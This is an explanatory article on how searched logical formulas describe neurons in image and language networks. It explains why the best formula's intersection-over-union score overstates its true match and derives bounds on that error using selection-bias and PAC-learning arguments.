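# When a searched logical formula overfits a neuron, and how to bound the error

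## How is a logical formula found for a neuron?

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and outputs a number called its activation. Training adjusts how strongly the neurons influence one another until the network does a task well, such as naming the scene in a photograph. Nobody chooses what an individual neuron will respond to, but some neurons in image networks respond to things people have words for, such as lamps or water. One branch of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) tries to find those words automatically.

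Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, proposed searching for a logical formula to describe a neuron. A program tries tens of thousands of formulas over labelled concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and reports the one that best overlaps the places where the neuron fires. The degree of overlap is used to measure how good the description is. Both the formula and its score may be misleading, because the program picks the formula that scores highest on one particular collection of images, and with so many candidates, some will score well there partly by luck. How much luck raises the score depends on the details of the search.

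### From activations to a yes/no mask

The search needs a probing dataset, which is a collection of images already labelled to show what is where. This dataset can differ considerably from the data the network was trained on. Each labelled property, such as "water", "blue", "bed" or "corridor", is a concept. Formally, a concept is a yes/no value for every pixel in every image. For example, "water" has the value yes at the pixels that show water.

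In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five annotated image collections into Broden, the source of the concept labels that Mu and Andreas later used. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black. A scene label such as "corridor" applies to every pixel in the photograph. Concepts also vary widely in frequency, with the average colour appearing in 59,250 images and the average scene in 38.

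The neuron has to take the same yes/no form before anyone can compare it with a concept. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a neuron applies the same computation to every region of the picture and produces a grid of activations, one per region. That grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the procedure first stretches it to the size of the concept labels, filling in the gaps by interpolation. It then sets a threshold $T_n$ for neuron $n$ such that the activation $f_n(x)$ exceeds it at 0.5% of all locations $x$ in the dataset:

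$$P(f_n(x) > T_n) = 0.005$$

The neuron's activation mask, $M_n$, is "on" at locations where the activation is above the threshold and "off" everywhere else. Every neuron is therefore "on" at about one location in 200, and the mask doesn't record how the activation varies below the threshold.

The score that compares a mask with a concept, or with a formula $F$ made of concepts, is intersection over union (IoU):

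$$\text{IoU}(n, F) = \frac{\text{number of locations where } M_n \text{ and } F \text{ are both on}}{\text{number of locations where at least one of them is on}}$$

If a neuron is on at 100 locations, a formula is true at 150, and the two overlap at 50, their union is 200 locations and the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. A perfect match scores 1. The IoU is calculated from totals over the whole dataset, not averaged over images, so a large lake affects the score more than a small pond.

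The simplest explanation of a neuron is the single concept with the highest IoU, which is the label that Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, assigns. Scores in this field are modest, and they counted a neuron as a detector for its best concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. They also had some evidence besides the score. Among the neurons that people had found interpretable in the top convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. When Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons of that layer with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so a direction in the network doesn't automatically match a concept. Both checks covered only single concepts.

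### The search for longer formulas

Mu and Andreas wanted descriptions that one word can't give. They allowed formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT, where the number of concepts is the formula's length. There are far too many such formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which extends formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width, here ten. For each neuron the procedure runs as follows:

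1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each formula in the beam to each concept by OR, by AND and by AND NOT, and compute the IoU of every result.
3. Keep the ten best formulas.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length, then report the formula with the highest IoU.

This scheme builds formulas from left to right. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, write the pattern as ((A ∘ B) ∘ C), where each ∘ stands for a connective. The search never considers a four-concept formula such as "(bed AND white) OR (sofa AND red)" because it doesn't fit this pattern.

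Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) explain in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* that step 3 pools the new formulas with those already in the beam and keeps the best ten. A short formula therefore stays in the beam until longer ones outscore it. This matters for interpreting the results because the best IoU on the probing dataset can never fall as the maximum length increases.

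How hard is it for an extra concept to earn its place? Suppose the formula so far has an intersection of $I$ locations with the neuron's mask and a union of $U$. Adding a concept by OR turns on some new locations, $a$ of them where the neuron is on and $b$ where it is off. The $a$ locations were already in the union, since the neuron is on there. So the new score is $(I + a)/(U + b)$, which beats the old one exactly when

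$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU only if the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.14, the neuron needs to be on at about one in eight of the new locations. That is well above its overall rate of one in 200, so most unrelated concepts will fail. But this is still a loose requirement by everyday standards of description, since seven of the eight new locations can be wrong. AND and AND NOT remove locations, which raises the IoU if the ratio of removed hits to removed false alarms is below the current IoU.

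The example that Mu and Andreas use to introduce the method is neuron 483 in the last convolutional layer of an image network called ResNet-18. These are its scores:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Most of the formula's score comes from "water". By the rule above, the search added "river" because the neuron is on at more than about an eighth of the river locations that aren't also labeled "water". It added "AND NOT blue" because the neuron is on at fewer than roughly 13% of the water and river locations that are blue. This means that the neuron fires on blue water too rarely for including those locations to raise the score, not that it never fires there.

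Each added concept raised the IoU by about 0.01, but the published scores have only two decimals, so the true gains could be anywhere between almost nothing and 0.02. Mu and Andreas also list the same formula for the same neuron at 0.13 elsewhere in the paper, a discrepancy larger than the gain from either concept. It probably has a mundane cause, but it's a reason not to rely on the second decimal.

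An IoU of 0.16 is also a loose fit, even though the formula looks precise. If the neuron and the formula were on at the same number of locations, the formula would be on at only about 28% of the locations where the neuron is on.

### The two experiments of 2020

Neuron 483 comes from the vision experiment. The network had learned to name scenes from the Places365 photo collection, and Mu and Andreas explained all 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Their probing dataset was ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, object parts and colours. Makinwa and colleagues, who reused the setup, count 22,210 images in the dataset.

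With single concepts, the mean IoU over the neurons was 0.059. With formulas of up to ten concepts it was 0.099, a rise of 68%. Gains beyond length ten were small, so Mu and Andreas used that length for the rest of their vision analysis. If the masks are again assumed to be equal in size, the typical neuron's mask shares about 11% of its locations with the single concept's mask and about 18% with the formula's. A later measurement on the same layer agrees fairly well. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that formulas of length three covered on average 15% of the locations where the neuron was on, and that the neuron was on at 18% of the locations the formula covered.

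Mu and Andreas report that the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is less impressive than it looks, because the best score can't go down when the maximum length goes up, so a test against "no difference" was very likely to find one. The p-value also treats the images as given, so it doesn't measure whether the gain would reappear on other photographs. Makinwa and colleagues similarly objected that the method scores its explanations by the metric it maximises, which favours longer formulas by design. In their runs on ResNet-18, formulas of length three had a higher IoU than the best single concept for 99.8% of the neurons.

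Some longer formulas are still persuasive. The best single concept for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 at length three and 0.17 at length ten, where the formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. This range of concepts makes it unlikely that the neuron responds specifically to bullrings. Mu and Andreas also inspected the length-ten formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

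Mu and Andreas also took how rarely two neurons shared an explanation as a sign that neurons specialise. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels in use belonged to one neuron alone. At length three the figure was 97%, and at length ten no two neurons shared a formula. Neurons may specialise, but formulas would also become unique if their later concepts were included by chance, since two neurons would rarely get the same ones.

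The second experiment used natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas trained a network on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (570,000 sentence pairs) and examined the 1,024 neurons of its penultimate layer. The probing dataset was the corpus's validation set of 10,000 pairs. Each neuron gives one activation per pair instead of one per pixel, and the mask is on wherever that activation is above zero.

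Mu and Andreas made two concepts from each of the 2,000 most common words and each part-of-speech tag, one for its appearance in the premise and one for its appearance in the hypothesis. This gave a little over 4,000 concepts. Four more record how much the two sentences' vocabulary overlaps. The search also had one extra operator, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning. Many neurons in the layer rarely or never fired, and Mu and Andreas kept only those active on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs.

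Mu and Andreas report that IoU rose with formula length here too, and kept rising past length 30. A formula with thirty concepts is hard to call an explanation. But the short formulas did reveal some plausible shortcuts. One neuron responds when the hypothesis contains "nobody", which strongly suggests contradiction in this corpus. When Mu and Andreas changed a hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered contradiction.

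In both experiments, the search and the scoring used the same data. Mu and Andreas describe no split, in the paper or its appendix, between examples for choosing the formula and examples for measuring its IoU. The sentence pairs come from a validation set and the photographs from a different collection than the training images, but this only separates the probing data from the network's training data. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), none of the four reviewers asked for separate examples for choosing and scoring formulas. Makinwa and colleagues proposed another measure, detection accuracy, which is how often the neuron fires on what the formula describes, among the images that contain it. This measure doesn't address the reuse of images. By detection accuracy, the longer formulas beat single concepts for only 43% of the neurons in ResNet-18.

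The figures from 2020 are out of date, and later researchers have changed the search. La Rosa and colleagues added a shortcut that cut the average number of formulas scored per neuron from 39,656 to 129. La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the beam search with an exact search. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses segmentation models to produce the concept masks. All of these methods still look for the formula with the highest IoU on a probing dataset.

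### Overfitting, and two questions that resemble it

The IoU in all these results is a sample IoU: the score of a formula on the probing dataset at hand. The same formula also has a population IoU, the score it would have on unlimited data from the same source. With the neuron's threshold fixed, and with $x$ now a location drawn at random from that source, it is

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{pop}}(n, F) = \frac{P(M_n(x) \text{ and } F(x) \text{ both on})}{P(M_n(x) \text{ or } F(x) \text{ on})}$$

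Nobody can compute this number exactly, but fresh annotated images give an estimate of it. The number covers only images from the same source, so a formula that fits holiday photographs but fails on satellite pictures is a different problem.

Overfitting means choosing a formula, or part of one, because of a sample IoU that does not hold on new data from the same source. This is easiest to see with rare concepts. Suppose six photographs in the dataset are labeled "canal", and in two of them the neuron happens to fire strongly on some boats. If that puts the neuron on at more than an eighth of the canal locations, the search will add "OR canal" to a formula whose IoU is 0.14. In the next thousand canal photographs, the neuron might be on at only 1% of the canal locations, and there the addition would lower the score. The rest of the formula may still be sound, since overfitting can be confined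 to a single concept, such as the last of ten.

The raw IoU doesn't show whether a formula beats chance. A formula that is true everywhere has an IoU equal to the share of locations at which the neuron is on. In the vision experiment that share is 0.005, so 0.16 is far above it. In the language experiment it can be very high. One neuron there reaches an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Most pairs must satisfy this formula, so the score may reflect little more than the neuron firing on over half of them. Mu and Andreas mark this neuron as unclear. Even in vision, 0.005 is too lenient a standard, because it is the score of one trivial formula, while the chosen formula was the best of tens of thousands searched. The fair comparison is with the best score that the same search finds for a neuron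 unrelated to the concepts.

A formula can beat chance, hold its score on new images and still be the wrong description. In the vision experiment, the search gave neuron 102 the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", with an IoU of 0.12. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Cradles and fire escapes have rails in new photographs too, so fresh data from the same source would probably confirm the score, but the description would still be misleading. Testing the description requires another kind of evidence, such as the effect of changing the input. Mu and Andreas took an image that several networks recognised as a swimming hole, a scene to which a "non-blue water" neuron contributes, and made the water blue. Many of the networks then classified it as a grotto. This result fits the formula well, but it comes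 from one hand-picked image.

The score's inflation is the winning formula's sample IoU minus its population IoU. Suppose neuron 483's formula has a population IoU of 0.12, and the same search on an unrelated neuron would reach 0.03. Then the formula scores well above chance and "non-blue water" may well be a good description, but the published IoU of 0.16 is still a third too high. Inflation of that size would matter most for the later concepts in a formula, which are often added for gains of about 0.01.

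## Why does the winning formula's score overstate its true match?

Any procedure that scores many candidates on one sample and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to overstate that candidate's true score, even if each individual score is unbiased. The average overstatement is called selection bias.

A standard illustration is an investor choosing an adviser. The investor asks each candidate to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall on each of 14 days, and will hire anyone who is right on at least 11. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin passes with probability 0.0287, so the test is strict for a single candidate. If ten candidates all guess and the investor looks only at the best record, the probability that it passes is $1 - (1 - 0.0287)^{10}$, or 0.253. With thirty guessers it is 0.583, so the investor needs a stricter standard for the best of thirty records than for one candidate's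 record.

The same thing happens when a program picks properties instead of advisers. The chi-square statistic, a common measure of association between two yes/no properties, averages about 1 when they are unrelated. Values above 3.84 conventionally count as significant because unrelated properties exceed that only 5% of the time. But even when none of the properties tested are associated, the highest of ten independent chi-square values averages about 3.8, and the highest of thirty about 5.6. According to *Overfitting Explained* (1997), overfitting in general happens because most modelling algorithms repeatedly pick the best of several components but judge it by the distribution for a single component, and so add components they should leave out. Beam search over formulas does not apply a significance test at all, so any rise in IoU, however small, can put a longer formula on top.

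### A short proof

Take a fixed list of formulas. Let $S_F$ be the sample IoU of formula $F$ and $\mu_F$ its population IoU, and suppose that $S_F$ is right on average for any formula named in advance. Let $B$ be the formula with the highest population IoU and $W$ the one that wins on the sample. Then $S_W \geq S_B$, because $W$ won, and $\mu_B \geq \mu_W$, because $B$ is truly the best. Averaging over all the samples that could have come up gives

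$$E[S_W] \;\geq\; E[S_B] = \mu_B \;\geq\; E[\mu_W]$$

So on average, the winner's sample IoU is at least as high as its population IoU, and strictly higher if any other formula has some chance of outscoring $B$ on the sample. The proof doesn't assume that the scores are independent or follow any particular distribution.

The proof simplifies in two places. First, IoU is a ratio of counts, so even a single formula's sample IoU is slightly off on average, though on a large dataset this error is much smaller than the random scatter. Second, the proof needs a list of formulas fixed in advance, but beam search uses the data to decide which longer formulas to score, so it may never score $B$. The proof therefore covers the first step of beam search, which tries every single concept, and the exact search of La Rosa and Gilpin. Later steps extend formulas that scored well partly by luck, and the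 extensions keep much of that luck, so I expect the bias to remain.

 

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler describe the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. They call the chosen option's average shortfall below its estimate "expected disappointment".

### How large the bias can be

Suppose $m$ formulas are equally good, and each sample IoU misses the population IoU by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$. The winner is then the formula with the largest error $\varepsilon_i$. A bound on the average size of that error takes one line. For any $\delta > 0$,

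$$e^{\delta E[\max \varepsilon_i]} \;\leq\; E\left[e^{\delta \max \varepsilon_i}\right] \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} E\left[e^{\delta \varepsilon_i}\right] = m\, e^{\sigma^2\delta^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives $E[\max \varepsilon_i] \leq \ln m/\delta + \sigma^2\delta/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2 \ln m}/\sigma$, which gives

$$E[\max \varepsilon_i] \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$$

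This proof appears in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) and also holds for correlated errors. For independent errors, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2018) gives a sharper value, which subtracts $(\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 1.154)/\sqrt{8 \ln m}$ from the multiplier $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$.

| Equally good, independent candidates | $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ | With the correction |
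|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| a million | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| a billion | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Suppose a thousand formulas all have a population IoU of 0.10, and each sample IoU has a standard error of 0.005. The winner's sample IoU will average about 0.116. The chance that it falls below 0.11, which is two standard errors above the population IoU, is about one in ten billion.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a billion multiplies it by only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so three times as much independent data would cancel that increase. A search over a few hundred formulas can therefore mislead badly on a small dataset, and a large dataset can make even a huge search fairly safe.

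### Close rivals and shared concepts

The bias also depends on how close the candidates' true scores are. For two candidates with independent errors and true scores $\Delta$ standard errors apart, the average overstatement is $0.56\,e^{-\Delta^2/4}$ standard errors. That is 0.56 for a tie, 0.21 for a gap of two standard errors and 0.06 for a gap of three. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation and still found that expected disappointment fell as the true values moved apart.

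For neuron 483, "water" scored 0.14 and "river" 0.08. If the standard error were 0.01, "river" would have had almost no chance of winning by luck, so including it in the search would have added almost nothing to the bias. Luck matters more in the later choices, because many possible third concepts change the IoU by about 0.01 or less and chance can easily reorder them. Neurons that no formula fits well have this problem from the first choice. La Rosa and Gilpin found that their exact search slows down greatly for neurons with an IoU below 0.04, because the combinations of concepts are all similar. Selection probably inflates the scores of these neurons most, in proportion to the size of the scores.

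Correlation between scores usually reduces the bias. Suppose every pair of candidates has errors with the same correlation $\rho$. As a proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) sets out, each error then splits into a part common to all candidates and a part of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i\right)$$

Here $\xi_0$ and all the $\xi_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The common part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts contribute to selection bias, so the bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the scores were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the winner among a thousand tied candidates scores about one standard error too high on average, instead of more than three.

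Formulas that share concepts are correlated in this way. "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and "(water OR river) AND NOT sand" agree everywhere except on the blue or sandy parts of the water, so if the choice of photographs happens to inflate one score, it will probably inflate the other. Choosing between them therefore adds little bias to the total score. But the last concept also adds little to the score, and the bias may still be large compared with that gain. The correlation also doesn't remove bias from earlier in the search. If "river" got into the formula by chance, every extension of "water OR river" starts from the same inflated score.

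*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Taking this similarity into account improved a guarantee against overfitting fourfold. The size of that improvement doesn't carry over to formulas, because selection bias depends on how strongly the errors in their IoUs are correlated, and raw agreement is a poor guide to that. Most concepts are absent from most pixels, so even two unrelated formulas agree almost everywhere.

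### Why real formulas fall below the simple estimate

La Rosa and Gilpin counted an average of 53,775 formulas scored per neuron in an ordinary beam search of width five on Broden. If these formulas were independent and equally good, the multiplier would be 4.7. The real multiplier for that set should be lower, mainly because most of the formulas are much worse than the top ones, and many of the rest share concepts with the top ones.

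Duplicate formulas have little effect on the multiplier, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a version of ADE20K with 847 concepts that never overlap. In that version, joining a new concept by AND gives a formula that is true nowhere, and joining it by AND NOT changes nothing. Only OR produces anything new, so roughly two thirds of the 37,979 formulas that beam search scored per neuron were useless. Removing them lowers the multiplier only from 4.6 to 4.3.

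The estimate isn't a strict upper bound for IoU because it assumes normal errors, which is doubtful for rare concepts, such as a scene that appears in only 38 photographs. A few images that match by chance can then raise the score more than would be expected under a normal distribution with the same standard error. Setting $m$ to the number of formulas scored can also make it too small, since the beam search would have scored different formulas on a different set of photographs.

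### What a rise with formula length can show

La Rosa and Gilpin define the candidates for maximum length $n$ as all formulas with *at most* $n$ concepts. Write this set as $\mathcal{L}_n$. Since $\mathcal{L}_n$ is contained in $\mathcal{L}_{n+1}$,

$$\max_{F \in \mathcal{L}_{n+1}} S_F \;\geq\; \max_{F \in \mathcal{L}_n} S_F$$

In an exact search, as in beam search, the best sample IoU never falls as the maximum formula length increases. However, the winner's population IoU can fall when a longer formula that scores well on the sample by chance replaces a shorter one with a better true match.

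The winning formula's score can easily rise by chance alone as the search adds concepts. Suppose each of 100 concepts would slightly lower the population IoU if added by OR, but has a 5% chance of raising the sample IoU. If their errors are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one raises it. The search will then add a concept that raises the sample IoU but makes the description worse.

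La Rosa and Gilpin note that the reachable IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could be unlimited in length. Real annotations can set a lower limit, since no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels. This may help explain why Mu and Andreas saw little improvement past length ten in the vision experiment but continued gains past length thirty in the language one. Most sentence pairs contain a distinct mix of words, so a long formula can single out individual pairs in many ways. Gains from luck also tend to shrink once the search has found the best accidental matches, so the levelling off in vision isn't evidence against overfitting.

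Mu and Andreas took the rise in mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 as a sign that the formulas capture behaviour beyond single concepts, and one of their NeurIPS reviewers called the plot of IoU against length "a good way to measure the effectiveness" of the explanations. But no neuron's score can fall when the search allows longer formulas, so a tiny p-value is easy to get. If ten neurons out of ten improve, a one-sided sign test already gives a p-value of about 0.001. Testing more neurons on the same photographs lowers it further without showing that the longer formulas hold on new photographs.

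Real compositional structure would also make the IoU rise as concepts are added. If a neuron responds to baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, then "baseball field" alone is a poor description, and adding the other two will raise both the population IoU and the sample IoU. The rise is therefore not evidence of either compositional structure or overfitting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings should be tested against explicit alternative hypotheses, because several popular methods give plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks. Here, a test that distinguishes the two hypotheses has to measure something other than the rise.

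Added concepts that are related in meaning may be a sign that a formula reflects more than luck, but part of its score can still be due to chance. The words in the formula were related for 50 of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected, which seems unlikely if they were picked by chance. However, related concepts also tend to appear in the same photographs, so a neuron that happens to fire on a few bathroom pictures could match "sink", "toilet" and "bathtub" together.

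Changing the input gives better evidence about a particular concept. Mu and Andreas report that one neuron that contributes to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", and this worked reliably unless the igloo was too small. This makes it hard to dismiss "igloo" as an accident of the probing dataset. But Mu and Andreas chose this example, and another reviewer complained that this part of their paper had "no large-scale measurements".

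How much of the average rise of 0.04 could be luck depends heavily on the standard error. With a billion tied, independent candidates and a standard error of 0.002, selection bias would be at most about 0.013, a third of the rise. With a standard error of 0.01, the bound is 0.064, more than the whole rise.

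## How many formulas are in play, and how large an error does that allow?

Estimating selection bias from tied candidates requires knowing how nearly equal the formulas are, how strongly their errors are correlated and how large each standard error is. Nobody has measured these for a real search. We can still bound the error without them by counting every formula the search could have returned and calculating how far the most misleading of their scores could plausibly be from its true value. The actual error may be far below this bound.

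### Probably approximately correct

The argument comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The theory concerns how many examples a program needs before its chosen rule will work on new ones. No number of examples makes this certain, so the guarantee includes two allowances. First, a sample can be unrepresentative by chance. If a set of photographs happened to contain no blue water, no search could discover how a neuron responds to blue water. The guarantee may therefore fail with some small probability $\delta$, which is why the name includes "probably". Second, even an ordinary sample is finite and misses fine detail, so the rule's performance may be off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which is why the name includes "approximately". The guarantee holds for any source of data, provided the examples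 are drawn independently from it.

The original version of the theory also assumed that one of the candidate rules is perfect. For neurons this would mean a formula with an IoU of 1, but real scores are far lower. Livni's (2017) lecture notes, *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property*, describe the "agnostic" setting, which drops the assumption and requires only that the chosen rule be nearly as good as the best one available. This setting also allows identical descriptions to have different outcomes, which suits neurons because they may fire on one patch of blue water and not on another with the same labels.

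In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ when a perfect rule exists and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic setting, which drops that assumption. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ then takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample "$\varepsilon$-representative" if *every* candidate's score on it is within $\varepsilon$ of that candidate's true score. On such a sample, the chosen formula's score is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, whether it was chosen by a beam search, an exact search or a person judging by eye. This is useful for beam search, whose path through the formulas is very hard to analyse.

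### Counting the formulas

The set that has to be representative is the formula class: all formulas the search could have returned, whatever the data had been. La Rosa and Gilpin give its size for formulas built from left to right out of distinct concepts. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and the three connectives, the number of formulas with at most $n$ concepts is

$$N_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} 3^{k-1} \cdot 1198 \cdot 1197 \cdots (1198 - k + 1)$$

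The term for $k = 3$, for example, is the product of 1,198 choices for the first concept, 1,197 for the second, 1,196 for the third, and three for each of the two connectives, or about 15 billion. The total is about $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ at length five and about $1.2 \times 10^{35}$ at length ten.

Each added concept multiplies the count by nearly 3,600, which adds about 8.2 to its natural logarithm. Only the logarithm enters the error bound, so the exact count matters little. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts in their vision experiment, not 1,198. Using the smaller number cuts the count of ten-concept formulas by more than half but lowers its logarithm only from 80.7 to 79.9.

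The count also includes some descriptions more than once. "Water OR river" and "river OR water" are counted separately, although they are true at exactly the same locations. A ten-concept formula can have at most 10! (about 3.6 million) such rearrangements, and most have far fewer because swapping concepts across different connectives usually changes the meaning. Even if every formula had 3.6 million, removing the duplicates would only lower the logarithm of the count from 80.7 to 65.6.

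The count includes all $10^{35}$ formulas, even though the beam search scores only tens of thousands, because the images determine which ones it scores. If "river" narrowly beats "lake" for the last place in the beam, the search scores thousands of formulas that begin with "river" and none that begin with "lake". With different images, "lake" could beat "river".

A short list of formulas helps only if it was fixed before anyone saw the data. If a program ranks all $10^{35}$ formulas on the images and then lists only the top one, that formula's score is just as inflated as if the program had published the whole ranking.

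The same issue arises when a method uses feedback from data to choose the text that precedes a question to a language model. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) bounds the chance of a misleading choice by adding up the chances for every candidate in the set, so the bound holds however the method picks among them.

### From one formula to all of them

Take a single formula $F$, named before anyone looks at the images. Keep only the locations where the neuron or the formula is on. Suppose there are $u$ of them and that they are independent. Each one is either a hit, where both are on, or a miss, where only one is. The sample IoU $S_F$ is then the share of hits, and the population IoU $\mu_F$ is the probability of a hit. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from its true value:

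$$P(|S_F - \mu_F| > \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2u\varepsilon^2}$$

For a single formula chosen in advance and 10,000 locations, the chance that the IoU is off by more than 0.02 is at most 0.0007.

Now consider all $N$ formulas in the class. Each has its own set of unlucky datasets, on which its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. By the union bound, the chance of getting a dataset that is unlucky for at least one formula is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

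$$P(\text{some } F \text{ has } |S_F - \mu_F| > \varepsilon) \leq 2N e^{-2u\varepsilon^2}$$

For the 15 billion formulas of length up to three, an error of 0.02 gives a right-hand side of about ten million, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A useful limit requires a larger $\varepsilon$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2u}}$$

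With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every formula in the class, including the one the search selects, has a sample IoU within this amount of its true IoU.

$u$ varies because each formula has its own union with the neuron's mask. But every union contains the whole mask, so the number of independent locations in the mask is a safe value of $u$ for all formulas.

### The theorem for neurons

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) applied this argument to neuron explanations in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat explaining a neuron as roughly the reverse of training a network, since we search for a label that matches a given neuron instead of a network that matches human labels. A theorem about the gap between training error and true error can therefore become one about the gap between sample similarity and true similarity.

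Their Theorem 3.1 covers any similarity score. Let $C$ be the set of candidate concepts, $D$ the probing dataset, $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ the similarity on that dataset and $\text{sim}$ the true similarity. Let $r(f, D, \delta)$ be an error that a single concept's score exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sup_{c \in C} \left|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f, c; D) - \text{sim}(f, c)\right| \leq r\!\left(f, D, \frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

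The symbol "sup" here means the largest value over all the concepts. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts is the union bound again. For IoU, Yan and colleagues give the rate

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(F_{11} + F_{10} + F_{01})}}$$

where $F_{11}$ counts the inputs on which neuron and concept are both on, and the other two terms count those on which only one is. The sum is the size of the union, so this agrees with the formula derived above. (The paper defines the $F$ terms as shares of the dataset, but its appendix derives the matching rate for another score from counts, and only counts make sense. With shares, a union covering 1% of the data would have an "error" of more than 13, on a score that cannot exceed 1.)

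By Corollary 3.2, the winner's true similarity is, with the same probability, at most $2r$ below that of the best concept in the set. The factor of two arises because the winner's score may be too high by $r$ while the best concept's score is too low by $r$. The theorem covers both exact and beam search, but the corollary covers a beam search only if it finds the highest sample score.

Yan and colleagues assume that the concept set is finite and that the probing inputs are independent draws from one source. They write that most existing methods meet both conditions, and cite Network Dissection as an example. Having a finite concept set is easy, and the set of formulas is also finite once they have a maximum length. Independence is doubtful for any method that scores pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

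### Two simulations

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data, where they could set the true similarity. The first simulation tested one concept at a time, without selection. The neuron was on for 5% of inputs. An ordinary concept was present in 5% of inputs and overlapped with the neuron on 3%, for a true IoU of about 0.43. A rare concept was present in only 0.1% of inputs, nearly always where the neuron was on, for a true IoU of about 0.02. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

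Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which neuron and concept agree, had the smallest errors in both settings, but that isn't a good reason to use it, since a concept that never occurs would agree with this neuron on 95% of inputs. For the rare concept, IoU had much smaller errors than recall, which is the share of the concept's inputs on which the neuron fires. The rare concept appears in about ten of 10,000 inputs, and recall depends only on those ten. IoU's denominator, the union, contains about 501 inputs, nearly all of them from the neuron's own mask. IoU is therefore less error-prone for rare concepts than one might expect, at least when the concept is a candidate on its own.

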